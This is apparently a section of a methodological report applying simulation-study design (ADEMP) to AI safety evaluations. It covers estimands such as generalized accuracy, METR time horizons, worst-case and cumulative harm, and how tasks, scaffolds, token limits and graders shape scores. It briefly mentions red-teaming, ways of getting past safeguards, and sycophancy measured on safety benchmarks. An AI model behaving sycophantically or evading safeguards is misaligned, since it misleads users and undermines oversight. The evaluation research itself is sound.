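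The aims given to red-teamers vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods. Some instructions ask for any harmful behaviour, while others name a single risk area such as medicine or cybersecurity. Their definitions of harm range from none at all to detailed categories with criteria for each. A total of 40 harmful outputs is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* lists questions to settle before red-teaming begins, including what is under test, which threat the exercise should recreate, which weakness it should look for and how to judge success. These questions would fit well under ADEMP's first heading, Aims.

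### Published attempts

Searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no AI safety evaluation that follows ADEMP. One could exist under another name or in a company's internal files.

The closest published work is Ye's, which applies ADEMP to a simulation study of confidence intervals for language-model benchmarks. The method is a way of computing intervals from repeated runs, and the performance measures are coverage and width. The bootstrap method fell clearly short of 95% coverage in 41 of 135 simulated conditions. Ye's study treats only the final calculation of an evaluation as the method, so it doesn't test the choice of tasks or the grader. Its real data come from mathematics problems rather than tests of dangerous behaviour.

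*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar design to the grading step. It compares six ways of estimating a model's true score from an unreliable grader's verdicts. The simulation varies the grader's accuracy between 60% and 80%, repeats each condition 1,000 times, and reports bias, coverage and interval width. For whole evaluations, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains how to get from a research question to a statistical analysis plan, an approach similar in spirit to ADEMP.

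Researchers have also used ADEMP with machine-learning systems as the methods. *Predictive Analytics of Varieties of Potatoes* (2024) compares a neural network and other classifiers that predict whether a potato variety will advance to the next round of field trials. ADEMP fits this study easily because the classifiers work on tables of numbers, which a program can simulate along with the right answers. Requests to an AI assistant, and judgements of whether its replies are harmful, are much harder to simulate.

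## What quantity does a safety evaluation estimate?

Assistant A's 2% harm rate in the fraud test could estimate its harm rate on the 1,000 requests tested, on every request the evaluator might have written, or on requests from real fraudsters. These are different estimands, and the choice among them affects both the estimate and its margin of error.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that an evaluation can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected score on the exact tasks in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar tasks.

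Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, express the same distinction mathematically. Write ρ(x) for the probability that the system succeeds at task x in one run, x₁ to x_M for the M tasks in the benchmark, and P(x) for the probability of drawing task x from the population. Then:

benchmark accuracy = ( ρ(x₁) + … + ρ(x_M) ) / M

generalized accuracy = Σ P(x) ρ(x), summed over every task in the population

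The formulas work for harm too, with ρ(x) as the probability of a harmful response.

Evaluators usually estimate either quantity by the average score on the benchmark, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ in how far that average may be from the truth. If the evaluator runs each task R times and the runs are independent, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is:

for benchmark accuracy: W / (MR)

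for generalized accuracy: τ² / M + W / (MR)

Here W is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), which is large when the system often succeeds on one run of a task and fails on the next. The variance of ρ between tasks is τ², which is large when the system is good at some tasks and bad at others. Extra runs shrink W/(MR) towards zero, but only extra tasks reduce τ²/M. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, with an average success rate of 48%. The standard error for the population was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

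Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating the two accuracies on simulated data and on 22 language models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (several languages). The simplest interval uses the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The standard deviation includes differences between questions, which add no uncertainty when the questions stay the same.

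Keller and colleagues also used a generalized linear mixed model, a type of statistical model that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version gives each language model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and sets

log( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a − d

The mixed model treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Averaging ρ over that curve gives generalized accuracy, because the curve also describes questions that the benchmark could have contained. When the model's assumptions were right, it produced similar estimates to plain averaging, with narrower intervals. If real difficulties don't follow the assumed curve, some of that extra precision may be false.

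A mixed model can also separate inconsistent answers to the same question from differences between questions. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each argument question, but their success varied more across the table questions. Extra runs would therefore improve an estimate of generalized accuracy more for the arguments than for the tables, where an evaluator would mainly need new questions.

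NIST notes that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose systems A and B each answer 100 questions, and each always gives the same answer to a given question. A gets 12 questions right that B gets wrong, B gets 8 right that A gets wrong, and on the other 80 they are both right or both wrong. A's benchmark accuracy is four points higher, with no uncertainty. But if the two systems were equally accurate across the population of questions, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time, so B could easily score higher on a new set of 100 questions.

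### Weights change the estimand

Milletarì and Kundu give an example with a population of two tasks. An agent succeeds at one of them 20% of the time and at the other 80% of the time. If the harder task makes up 75% of the population, generalized accuracy is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35

Accuracy is 0.5 on a benchmark that contains each task once and weights the tasks equally. More runs won't make the two numbers equal, because 0.5 is the correct value of a different estimand. An evaluator who takes a plain average has chosen equal weights, whether or not the tasks are equally common in use.

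She also has to decide how much a family of similar tasks should count. Suppose a benchmark contains 16 phishing tasks, on which an agent has a harm rate of 10%, and one sabotage task, on which its harm rate is 50%. Weighting each task equally gives an overall rate of 12%, and weighting each family equally gives 30%. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a compromise, in which each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Here that would give 18%.

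As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, weighting tasks equally targets a randomly drawn task, while weighting families equally targets a randomly drawn family. METR's weights amount to drawing families with probability proportional to the square root of their size. This keeps a large family from dominating the result, but it is hard to name a real population with those proportions.

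### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, METR's best-known measure, describes a system's ability by how long tasks take skilled humans. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled human two hours. The system usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the human. METR prioritizes measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

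Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon relative to a distribution D of tasks, each with a human completion time. Let p(t) be a system's average probability of success on tasks from D that take humans time t, and assume that p(t) falls steadily as t increases. The q-time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = q. The horizon is undefined until D is specified. Nguyen and Fithian analysed a METR suite of 228 tasks in 79 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, and programs can score them.

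In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve it uses to estimate p(t), which is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the system completes each task half the time, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mixture of the two for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the others. A system's horizon therefore doesn't show whether it can carry out a particular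 cyberattack.

The estimates also depend heavily on which tasks are in the suite. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a 170-task suite with the 228-task one. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models released since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changed horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise. It had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks, and it acknowledges that "the quantity being estimated" changed slightly.

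A few tasks can substantially change an estimated time horizon. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the difference came from five AI research tasks on which the model did especially well. In another note, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Because it doesn't specify the tasks, "the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6" is an incomplete description of an estimand.

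METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using results from 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the systems' successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, each doubling raised it by roughly the same amount, as METR assumes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

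The flexible curve predicted results on held-out task families better than a straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, which covered weighting by task, by family and by METR's square-root rule. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the choice between them makes little difference for recent AI. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

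Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each system an ability score, which has no unit of time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's method may therefore estimate general ability on the suite well, but time horizons less well.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, questions whether the horizon refers to a typical task or to an average over tasks. Suppose three one-hour tasks have success rates of 100%, 90% and 20%. The typical (median) rate is 90%, but the average is 70%. An hour is therefore within the system's 80% horizon if the horizon refers to a typical task, but beyond it if the horizon refers to the average. Moss argues that METR's horizons refer to a typical task and overstate capability at 80% success by a factor of about ten. In METR's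 own checks, by contrast, some reasonable alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Nguyen and Fithian's definition uses the average, but even if everyone accepted it, they would still need to determine whose estimate is closest.

Human time also needs a definition. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts by professionals who are new to the task, and says that an arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes humans 30% longer than METR estimated, every horizon is also 30% longer, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate is therefore a more robust estimand than any single horizon, though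 the switch to 228 tasks did change it.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. These additions change D again, so a fair comparison over time requires results for old and new systems on the same tasks.

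### Is the test set the whole population?

Evaluators can treat a fixed test set as the whole population of interest or as a sample from a wider one. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, do both with a benchmark of 128 business tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, software tools and databases. They treat a system's score as a census of the 128 tasks and report it without a standard error. When they compare systems, they ask whether the order would hold on another benchmark built in the same way, so they resample the tasks and compute an interval for the difference. They rank one system above another only if the interval excludes zero. They make no claim about business tasks in general, because they generated the 128 tasks with their own procedure.

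The census view suits a list that is complete for its purpose. Suppose a developer has promised to fix 40 known ways of getting past an assistant's safeguards. If three of them still work, we can conclude without sampling theory that the job is unfinished. But we can't conclude anything about a 41st way. A census of tasks also leaves some randomness in the scores. Stenstrom and colleagues ran each system once, so they have a complete record of each run, but a system's expected score on the same tasks could be higher or lower than the one they recorded.

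An evaluator who treats the tasks as a sample can make claims about unseen tasks that the same process could have produced. Milletarì and Kundu stress that independent draws from one population are an assumption, which may be wrong if someone chose the tasks deliberately or if the tasks are related. METR treats its tasks as a sample and resamples task families, then tasks, then runs. On its original suite, METR estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Yet METR describes the distribution behind its tasks as "not super well-defined". The interval indicates how much the estimate might change with other tasks of the same sort, but not whether the suite is missing a whole type of work.

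Whether the sampling assumption is reasonable depends on how the evaluator obtained the tasks. Even if the assumption is reasonable, a claim about deployment needs a different estimand, the expected score over the target distribution. This distribution consists of the situations the evaluation is meant to support a claim about and how often each occurs. If an evaluator writes blunt requests for help with fraud and real fraudsters are subtle, a narrow interval for the expected score on all blunt requests is of little use to the company.

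NIST lets evaluators choose between benchmark and generalized accuracy but asks them to state which one they chose. This is sensible because each is defensible for some purposes. For a release decision, a company needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy and a separate argument that the test resembles real use.

### Average, worst-case and cumulative harm

An average is only one way to summarise how dangerous a system is. Consider an assistant that receives three kinds of request:

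| Kind of request | Share of use | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01% |
| Borderline | 0.9% | 1% |
| Written to defeat the safeguards | 0.1% | 40% |

The average harm rate, weighted by use, is 0.059%, or about one response in 1,700. A benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of prompt would give 13.7%. The harm rate for the worst kind is 40%, and the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 independent uses is 45%. All four figures are correct. An operator who wants to predict the number of harmful responses needs the average weighted by use. A developer worried about determined attackers needs the rate for the worst kind, because attackers choose their own prompts.

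The worst case over prompts is the largest value of ρ(x) for any prompt x in a stated set, regardless of how common each prompt is. It is hard to estimate, because the highest observed rate can be far too high when each prompt is run only a few times. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a true harm rate of 1%, and an evaluator runs each one ten times. There is a 99% chance that at least one prompt will produce two or more harmful responses, for an observed rate of 20% or higher. The evaluator can correct this by running the worst-looking prompts again and using only the new results. If the set is all possible prompts, the estimate tends to be too low instead, because a worse prompt may exist that nobody has tried.

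Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one harmful act over many uses. If each use has the same probability p of harm and the uses are independent, the chance over N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the probability p of a harmful act in a single use is 0.1%, the probability of at least one harmful act is 9.5% over 100 independent uses, 63% over 1,000 and 99.3% over 5,000. To keep this risk below 1% over a million uses, p must be at most about one in 100 million. Showing that with 95% confidence by direct testing would take about 300 million independent runs with no harmful acts.

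The formula can be badly wrong even when p is right. Suppose 1,000 people each have an agent repeat a different task 1,000 times, and the average harm rate across the tasks is 0.1%. Each person has a 63% chance of experiencing harm if every task has that rate, but 999 of the 1,000 people are safe if one task always causes harm and the others never do. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about success rates. The evaluator should apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because applying it to the average rate generally gives a different quantity. If each use is instead an independent random draw from all the tasks, applying the formula to the average rate is correct.

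METR's data contain strong patterns of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures if runs were independent and success depended only on the AI system and the length of the task. The actual figure was 83%.

The expected number of harmful acts is pN, whether or not the acts are independent. In the example of the 1,000 people, it is one per person under both patterns. An operator may need only this number if the losses are small and add up. If a single act would be a catastrophe, she needs the chance of at least one, so she has to know how harm clusters.

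Retries also matter for dangerous abilities, because an attacker who can easily try again needs only one attempt to work. Milletarì and Kundu compared the language model Qwen-3.8-27b with a version trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The trained version had a higher average success rate in all five of their business scenarios, by 4 to 15 percentage points, but its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts was almost the same as the original's. If the tasks had been cyberattacks, the training would have saved time for an attacker willing to keep trying, but made few new attacks possible.

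### The effect of giving people AI

In a human uplift study, the estimand is the average effect of access to an AI system on people's results in a stated population. If Y(1) is a person's result with access and Y(0) is the same person's result without it, the estimand is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over that population. Nobody can observe both results for one person under the same conditions, so researchers randomly assign people to have access or not and compare the groups.

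*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines such a trial as one that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome. It also documents conflicting meanings of "uplift". RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to real-world harm by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, measured without human participants.

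Access to an AI system and use of it are different treatments. Suppose 30% of participants with access complete a task, compared with 20% of those without. The effect of access is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that only half of the group with access used the system, and nobody in the comparison group did. If access made no difference to people who didn't use the system, the effect on those who did was 20 points. Some people in the comparison group may use AI without permission, which tends to make a helpful system look less helpful.

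The estimand also depends on the comparison condition. A trial that compares a new model with no AI estimates a different effect from one that compares it with last year's model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the baseline already includes help from AI. The population is also part of the estimand, since a system that greatly helps novices may add little for experts.

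An average effect can hide the result that matters most for safety. Suppose access to AI raises the average score on a laboratory task by five points out of 100. Every participant might have gained five points, or one in 20 might have gone from complete failure to complete success. If the danger comes from people who can finish the whole task, the estimand should be the change in the share of participants who finish it.

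## What must a benchmark's data-generating mechanism specify?

A system's probability of success at a given task, ρ(x), can change with the memory of the computer it works on, the number of attempts it gets, or the program that marks the result. A benchmark's data-generating mechanism is the full procedure, including any random steps, that takes a system and produces scored runs. Two evaluators with different mechanisms can give the same system the same tasks and report different scores without either making a mistake.

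A benchmark's data-generating mechanism is harder to specify than that of most simulation studies. In a simulation study, the data are complete before the researcher applies a method to them, but an agent changes its environment as it works, so the environment keeps producing new data until the run ends. The evaluator then needs a grader to decide what happened.

### From a task to a score

A score comes from four steps. The evaluator draws a task, sets up the environment, runs the system through its scaffold and grades the run. Each step can turn out in more than one way, so the expected score is a sum over all the possibilities:

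E[S] = Σ P(x) · P(e | x) · P(r | x, e, A, c) · P(s | x, r) · s

P(x) is the probability of drawing task x, which is 1/M in a fixed benchmark of M equally weighted tasks. P(e | x) is the probability that task x starts with its environment in state e, for example with every machine working or with one down. The third factor is the probability of run r, the complete record of what the system did and how the environment responded. This probability also depends on the system under test, A, and the conditions c set by the evaluator, such as a time limit. P(s | x, r) is the probability that the grader gives that run the score s. It is 0 or 1 if the grader is a program with a fixed rule, but a language model may score the same run differently on two occasions.

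Suppose 70% of the tasks in an agent test involve phishing emails and 30% involve breaking into a server. The environment starts correctly for 95% of the phishing tasks and 80% of the server tasks, which need several linked machines. When it does, the agent carries out the harmful job in 10% of phishing runs and 40% of server runs. The grader recognises 90% of harmful runs and never flags a harmless one, and the evaluator counts a broken environment as a safe run. The expected harm rate is

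0.7 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 14.6%

With working environments and a perfect grader, the expected score would be 19%. A reader who sees only the 14.6% can't tell how much of it reflects the agent and how much reflects the setup. A report therefore has to state anything that changes one of the four probabilities, because it also changes the expected score.

### Choosing and discarding tasks

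To specify P(x), the evaluator first states which tasks were eligible, for example requests in English for help with defrauding individuals. Readers then know that the result can't support a claim about fraud against banks. She also explains how she obtained the tasks. If people wrote them, readers need to know the writers' instructions and expertise. If a program drew them from a larger collection, readers need to know the collection and the selection probabilities. They also need the weights to recompute the average, and the family labels to judge how many independent tasks there are. Showing that the tasks resemble real use takes separate evidence, even if the eligibility rule is exact.

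Filters are easy to forget and can change a result substantially. Suppose the evaluator in the fraud test wrote 2,500 requests, then discarded 1,500 that an older assistant always refused. Assistant A helped with 20 of the 1,000 she kept, or 2%. If A would also have refused all the discarded requests, its harm rate is 0.8% for the population of all 2,500 requests, while 2% is still correct for the filtered population.

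Some filters result from technical problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. A system that solved 334 of the 477, or 70%, could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. Other filters are deliberate. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, dropped saturated tasks, which no longer separate strong systems because nearly all of them succeed. This makes the benchmark more informative about strong systems, but it tends to lower their scores even if they perform as before.

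### Setting up the environment

A report has to describe the environment's starting state and the system's tools and network access, because these can change what a task measures. Many coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, so the fix may be in the project's saved history or online. An agent that can reach either may find the fix instead of working it out, and its score then measures a different ability. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, deletes the history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring. It also blocks network access except to an approved list of sites that distribute software packages.

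A benchmark should also specify its computing resources, because they can change the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tests one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. In the strictest setting, each task's recommended memory was also its ceiling, and the software killed any task that exceeded it, even briefly. Removing the ceiling raised the success rate by six percentage points and cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%. Raising the ceiling to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, and the change in success rate was within the noise. Above that level, the agent began to succeed with approaches that tight limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory raised the success rate by only 1.54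 points. Anthropic recommends stating both the resources guaranteed to each task and the limit at which the software kills it.

Some environments contain simulated people. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a second language model plays the customer, and Epoch reports that the choice of this model can substantially affect the score. A simulated fraudster who gives up after one refusal puts less pressure on an assistant than one who rephrases the request ten times. The evaluator should name the model behind each simulated user or other agent, publish its instructions, and keep it the same for every system being compared.

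### Prompts, scaffolds and limits

The conditions of the run include the prompts, the scaffold, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the limits on tokens and time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. Sampling settings such as temperature control how random the model's output is.

For simple questions, prompt wording may matter little with current models. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond. The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant with 198 questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. However, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite an older finding that prompt formatting alone could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage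 points.

Scaffolds matter more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch reports that switching the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. However, each task ran only once per scaffold, and the noise was of the same order, at 0.133, or two tasks. Separating the scaffold's effect from the noise would take more repetitions.

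Limits on tokens and answer submissions can also have large effects on scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six language models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from more tokens, which is in that benchmark's own points.

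| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from more tokens | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

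The gains from more tokens varied widely between models on the first two benchmarks, and the FrontierMath results rest on only 12 problems. Gains were small on the two software benchmarks partly because their usual token limits were already high. *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this and related work, reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks when the token limit increased from one million to ten million.

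The gains from repeated submissions also depend on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, and scoring only the first or last submission lowered most results. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for many cyberattacks, because an intruder can usually see whether an attack has worked, but it is usually unavailable to someone with an exam-style question.

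A low token limit is a particular problem in tests of dangerous abilities, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The estimated trend for models released over the past year also became about 60% steeper. If success is still rising at the highest limit tested, the result is a lower bound on what the system can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against tokens, which shows what attackers with different budgets could do.

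### A scaffold that removed the answer options

Most of these experiments measured capability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds also change scores on safety benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses in total. Gringras registered the plan in advance and treated average changes of up to two points as negligible.

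Two scaffolds stayed within that margin: one that had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and one that used several agents. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate "workers" and combines their answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

Much of this drop may reflect a change in question format rather than in safety. When the map-reduce scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the workers answered an open-ended question. In a follow-up, Gringras asked five models the same questions in both formats. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 on the sycophancy benchmark, but lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 9.2. A different scaffold that gave every worker the whole question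 barely changed the results, with 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers scored as correct or safe both with and without it. The format comparison is harder to interpret because a program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

The averages also combine opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A safety score from one scaffold is therefore poor evidence about another, even when the average effect is small. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which is a reason for caution, but the overall map-reduce effect remained when he left that model out.

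### Grading rules, versions and repetitions

A report has to name the grader and give its exact rule, including which submission counts and how partial successes and unreadable answers are scored. Gringras calculated that detecting refusals by keyword, instead of with a language model judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. An evaluator has to measure the grader's error rate separately, because the rule doesn't show it.

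The benchmark's version matters because maintainers keep repairing tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the corrected version, 2.1, 19 agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, though their ranking hardly changed. A company that compared a new agent on version 2.1 with an old one on version 2.0 could mistake the effect of the repairs for progress. If the company used a fixed score as its limit on hacking ability, the same agent could be under the limit on version 2.0 and over it on version 2.1.

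Statisticians store the random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so that others can repeat a simulation exactly. Siepe and colleagues note that results also depend on software versions, yet only 2% of the psychology studies they reviewed fully described the computing environment. An AI evaluator can store seeds for drawing tasks and building environments, but many companies that host models don't let her set the model's seed. Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 18 software-engineering papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Because an evaluator may not be able to regenerate a run, she should save its full transcript, with the date and the model version.

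An evaluator should also state how many times she ran each task. Princeton University researchers ran each task five times in their work on agent reliability. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks evaluators to report how much each task's results vary, as well as the average. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix, or to keep away from risky work, than one that fails unpredictably.

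### Where the system ends

The formula separates the system under test, A, from the conditions, c, but the evaluator decides where to put the boundary. For example, the scaffold is part of the conditions if she wants to compare language models, but part of the system if she wants to know whether a finished product is safe.

| Part of the setup | To compare models | To test a product |
|---|---|---|
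| Model version | system | system |
| Scaffold, tools and standing instructions | mechanism | system |
| Sampling settings | mechanism | system |
| Hosting company and its technical limits | mechanism | system |
| Tasks, weights and filters | mechanism | mechanism |
| Starting state and simulated users | mechanism | mechanism |
| Token limits, time limits and attempts | mechanism | mechanism, unless the product sets them |
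| Grader and scoring rule | mechanism | mechanism |

Some items, such as reasoning effort, could count as either part of the model or a setting. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and GPT-5 with minimal effort as two different models.

Hardy and colleagues also measured how much the boundary matters, using nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They define the reliability of a ranking as the share of the relevant variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. For models, with n tasks and k scaffolds, it is

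V_model / ( V_model + V_model×task / n + V_model×scaffold / k + V_rest / (nk) )

V_model is the variance between models. V_model×task is large when different models are good at different tasks, and V_model×scaffold is large when different models suit different scaffolds. V_rest is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the V_model×task and V_rest terms in the denominator but not the V_model×scaffold term. If V_model×scaffold equals V_model and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67 however many tasks the evaluator adds. With eight scaffolds, the limit is 0.89.

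Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the models' reliability by less than 0.1 on every benchmark. These estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the rest had three. Still, a leaderboard can be a poor guide to which model is best even when it is a good guide to which product to choose.

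The hosting company can matter as much as the scaffold. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same open model once through each of two hosts, and it scored 26 with one and 62 with the other. They later found that the first host rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks needed 13. The second host cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, an eighth of the length it advertised. Reporting only the model's name would have hidden both limits. Stenstrom and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a closed model on its own, because outsiders never control how its developer hosts it. Averaging over scaffolds, as Hardy and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem, since a closed model may have only one host.

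In a safety evaluation, the boundary should depend on the threat. Attackers with direct access to a model can build their own scaffold, so a claim that the model can't help with a cyberattack should not rest on tests with only one scaffold. A bank that wants to know how its customer-service assistant behaves needs to test it with the bank's own scaffold and may not need to test any other.

The boundary also affects what the evaluator should hold constant. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends grading every system the same way but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find the best a model can do. Evaluators can then easily favour one system by tuning its prompts for longer, so NAAIMES asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

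### Which conditions to vary

An evaluator who varies the conditions needs a design for combining them, as in a simulation study. McFadyen and colleagues used a fully factorial design, combining every model with every benchmark and both kinds of feedback. With five runs per task, this comes to nearly 24,000 runs. Five factors with two levels each would make 32 combinations, or 6,400 runs per system at 200 runs per combination.

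Varying one factor at a time takes fewer runs but can miss interactions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the higher token limit added 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they didn't. An evaluator who tested the higher limit only without feedback would have found about half the gain available to someone who can check answers.

Leaderboards often have no experimental design. One benchmark that Hardy and colleagues studied had 24 models and two scaffolds, but results for only 26 of the 48 possible pairs. Such gaps do the most harm when they follow a pattern. If evaluators run the newest models only in the newest scaffold, nobody can tell whether the models or the scaffold improved the scores.

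Siepe and colleagues also describe the scattershot design, which uses a few distinct scenarios that may copy real cases. A developer whose model is in three products may find it more useful to test those three setups than 32 artificial ones. The developer would learn how safe each product is, but not which part of the setup makes one safer than another.

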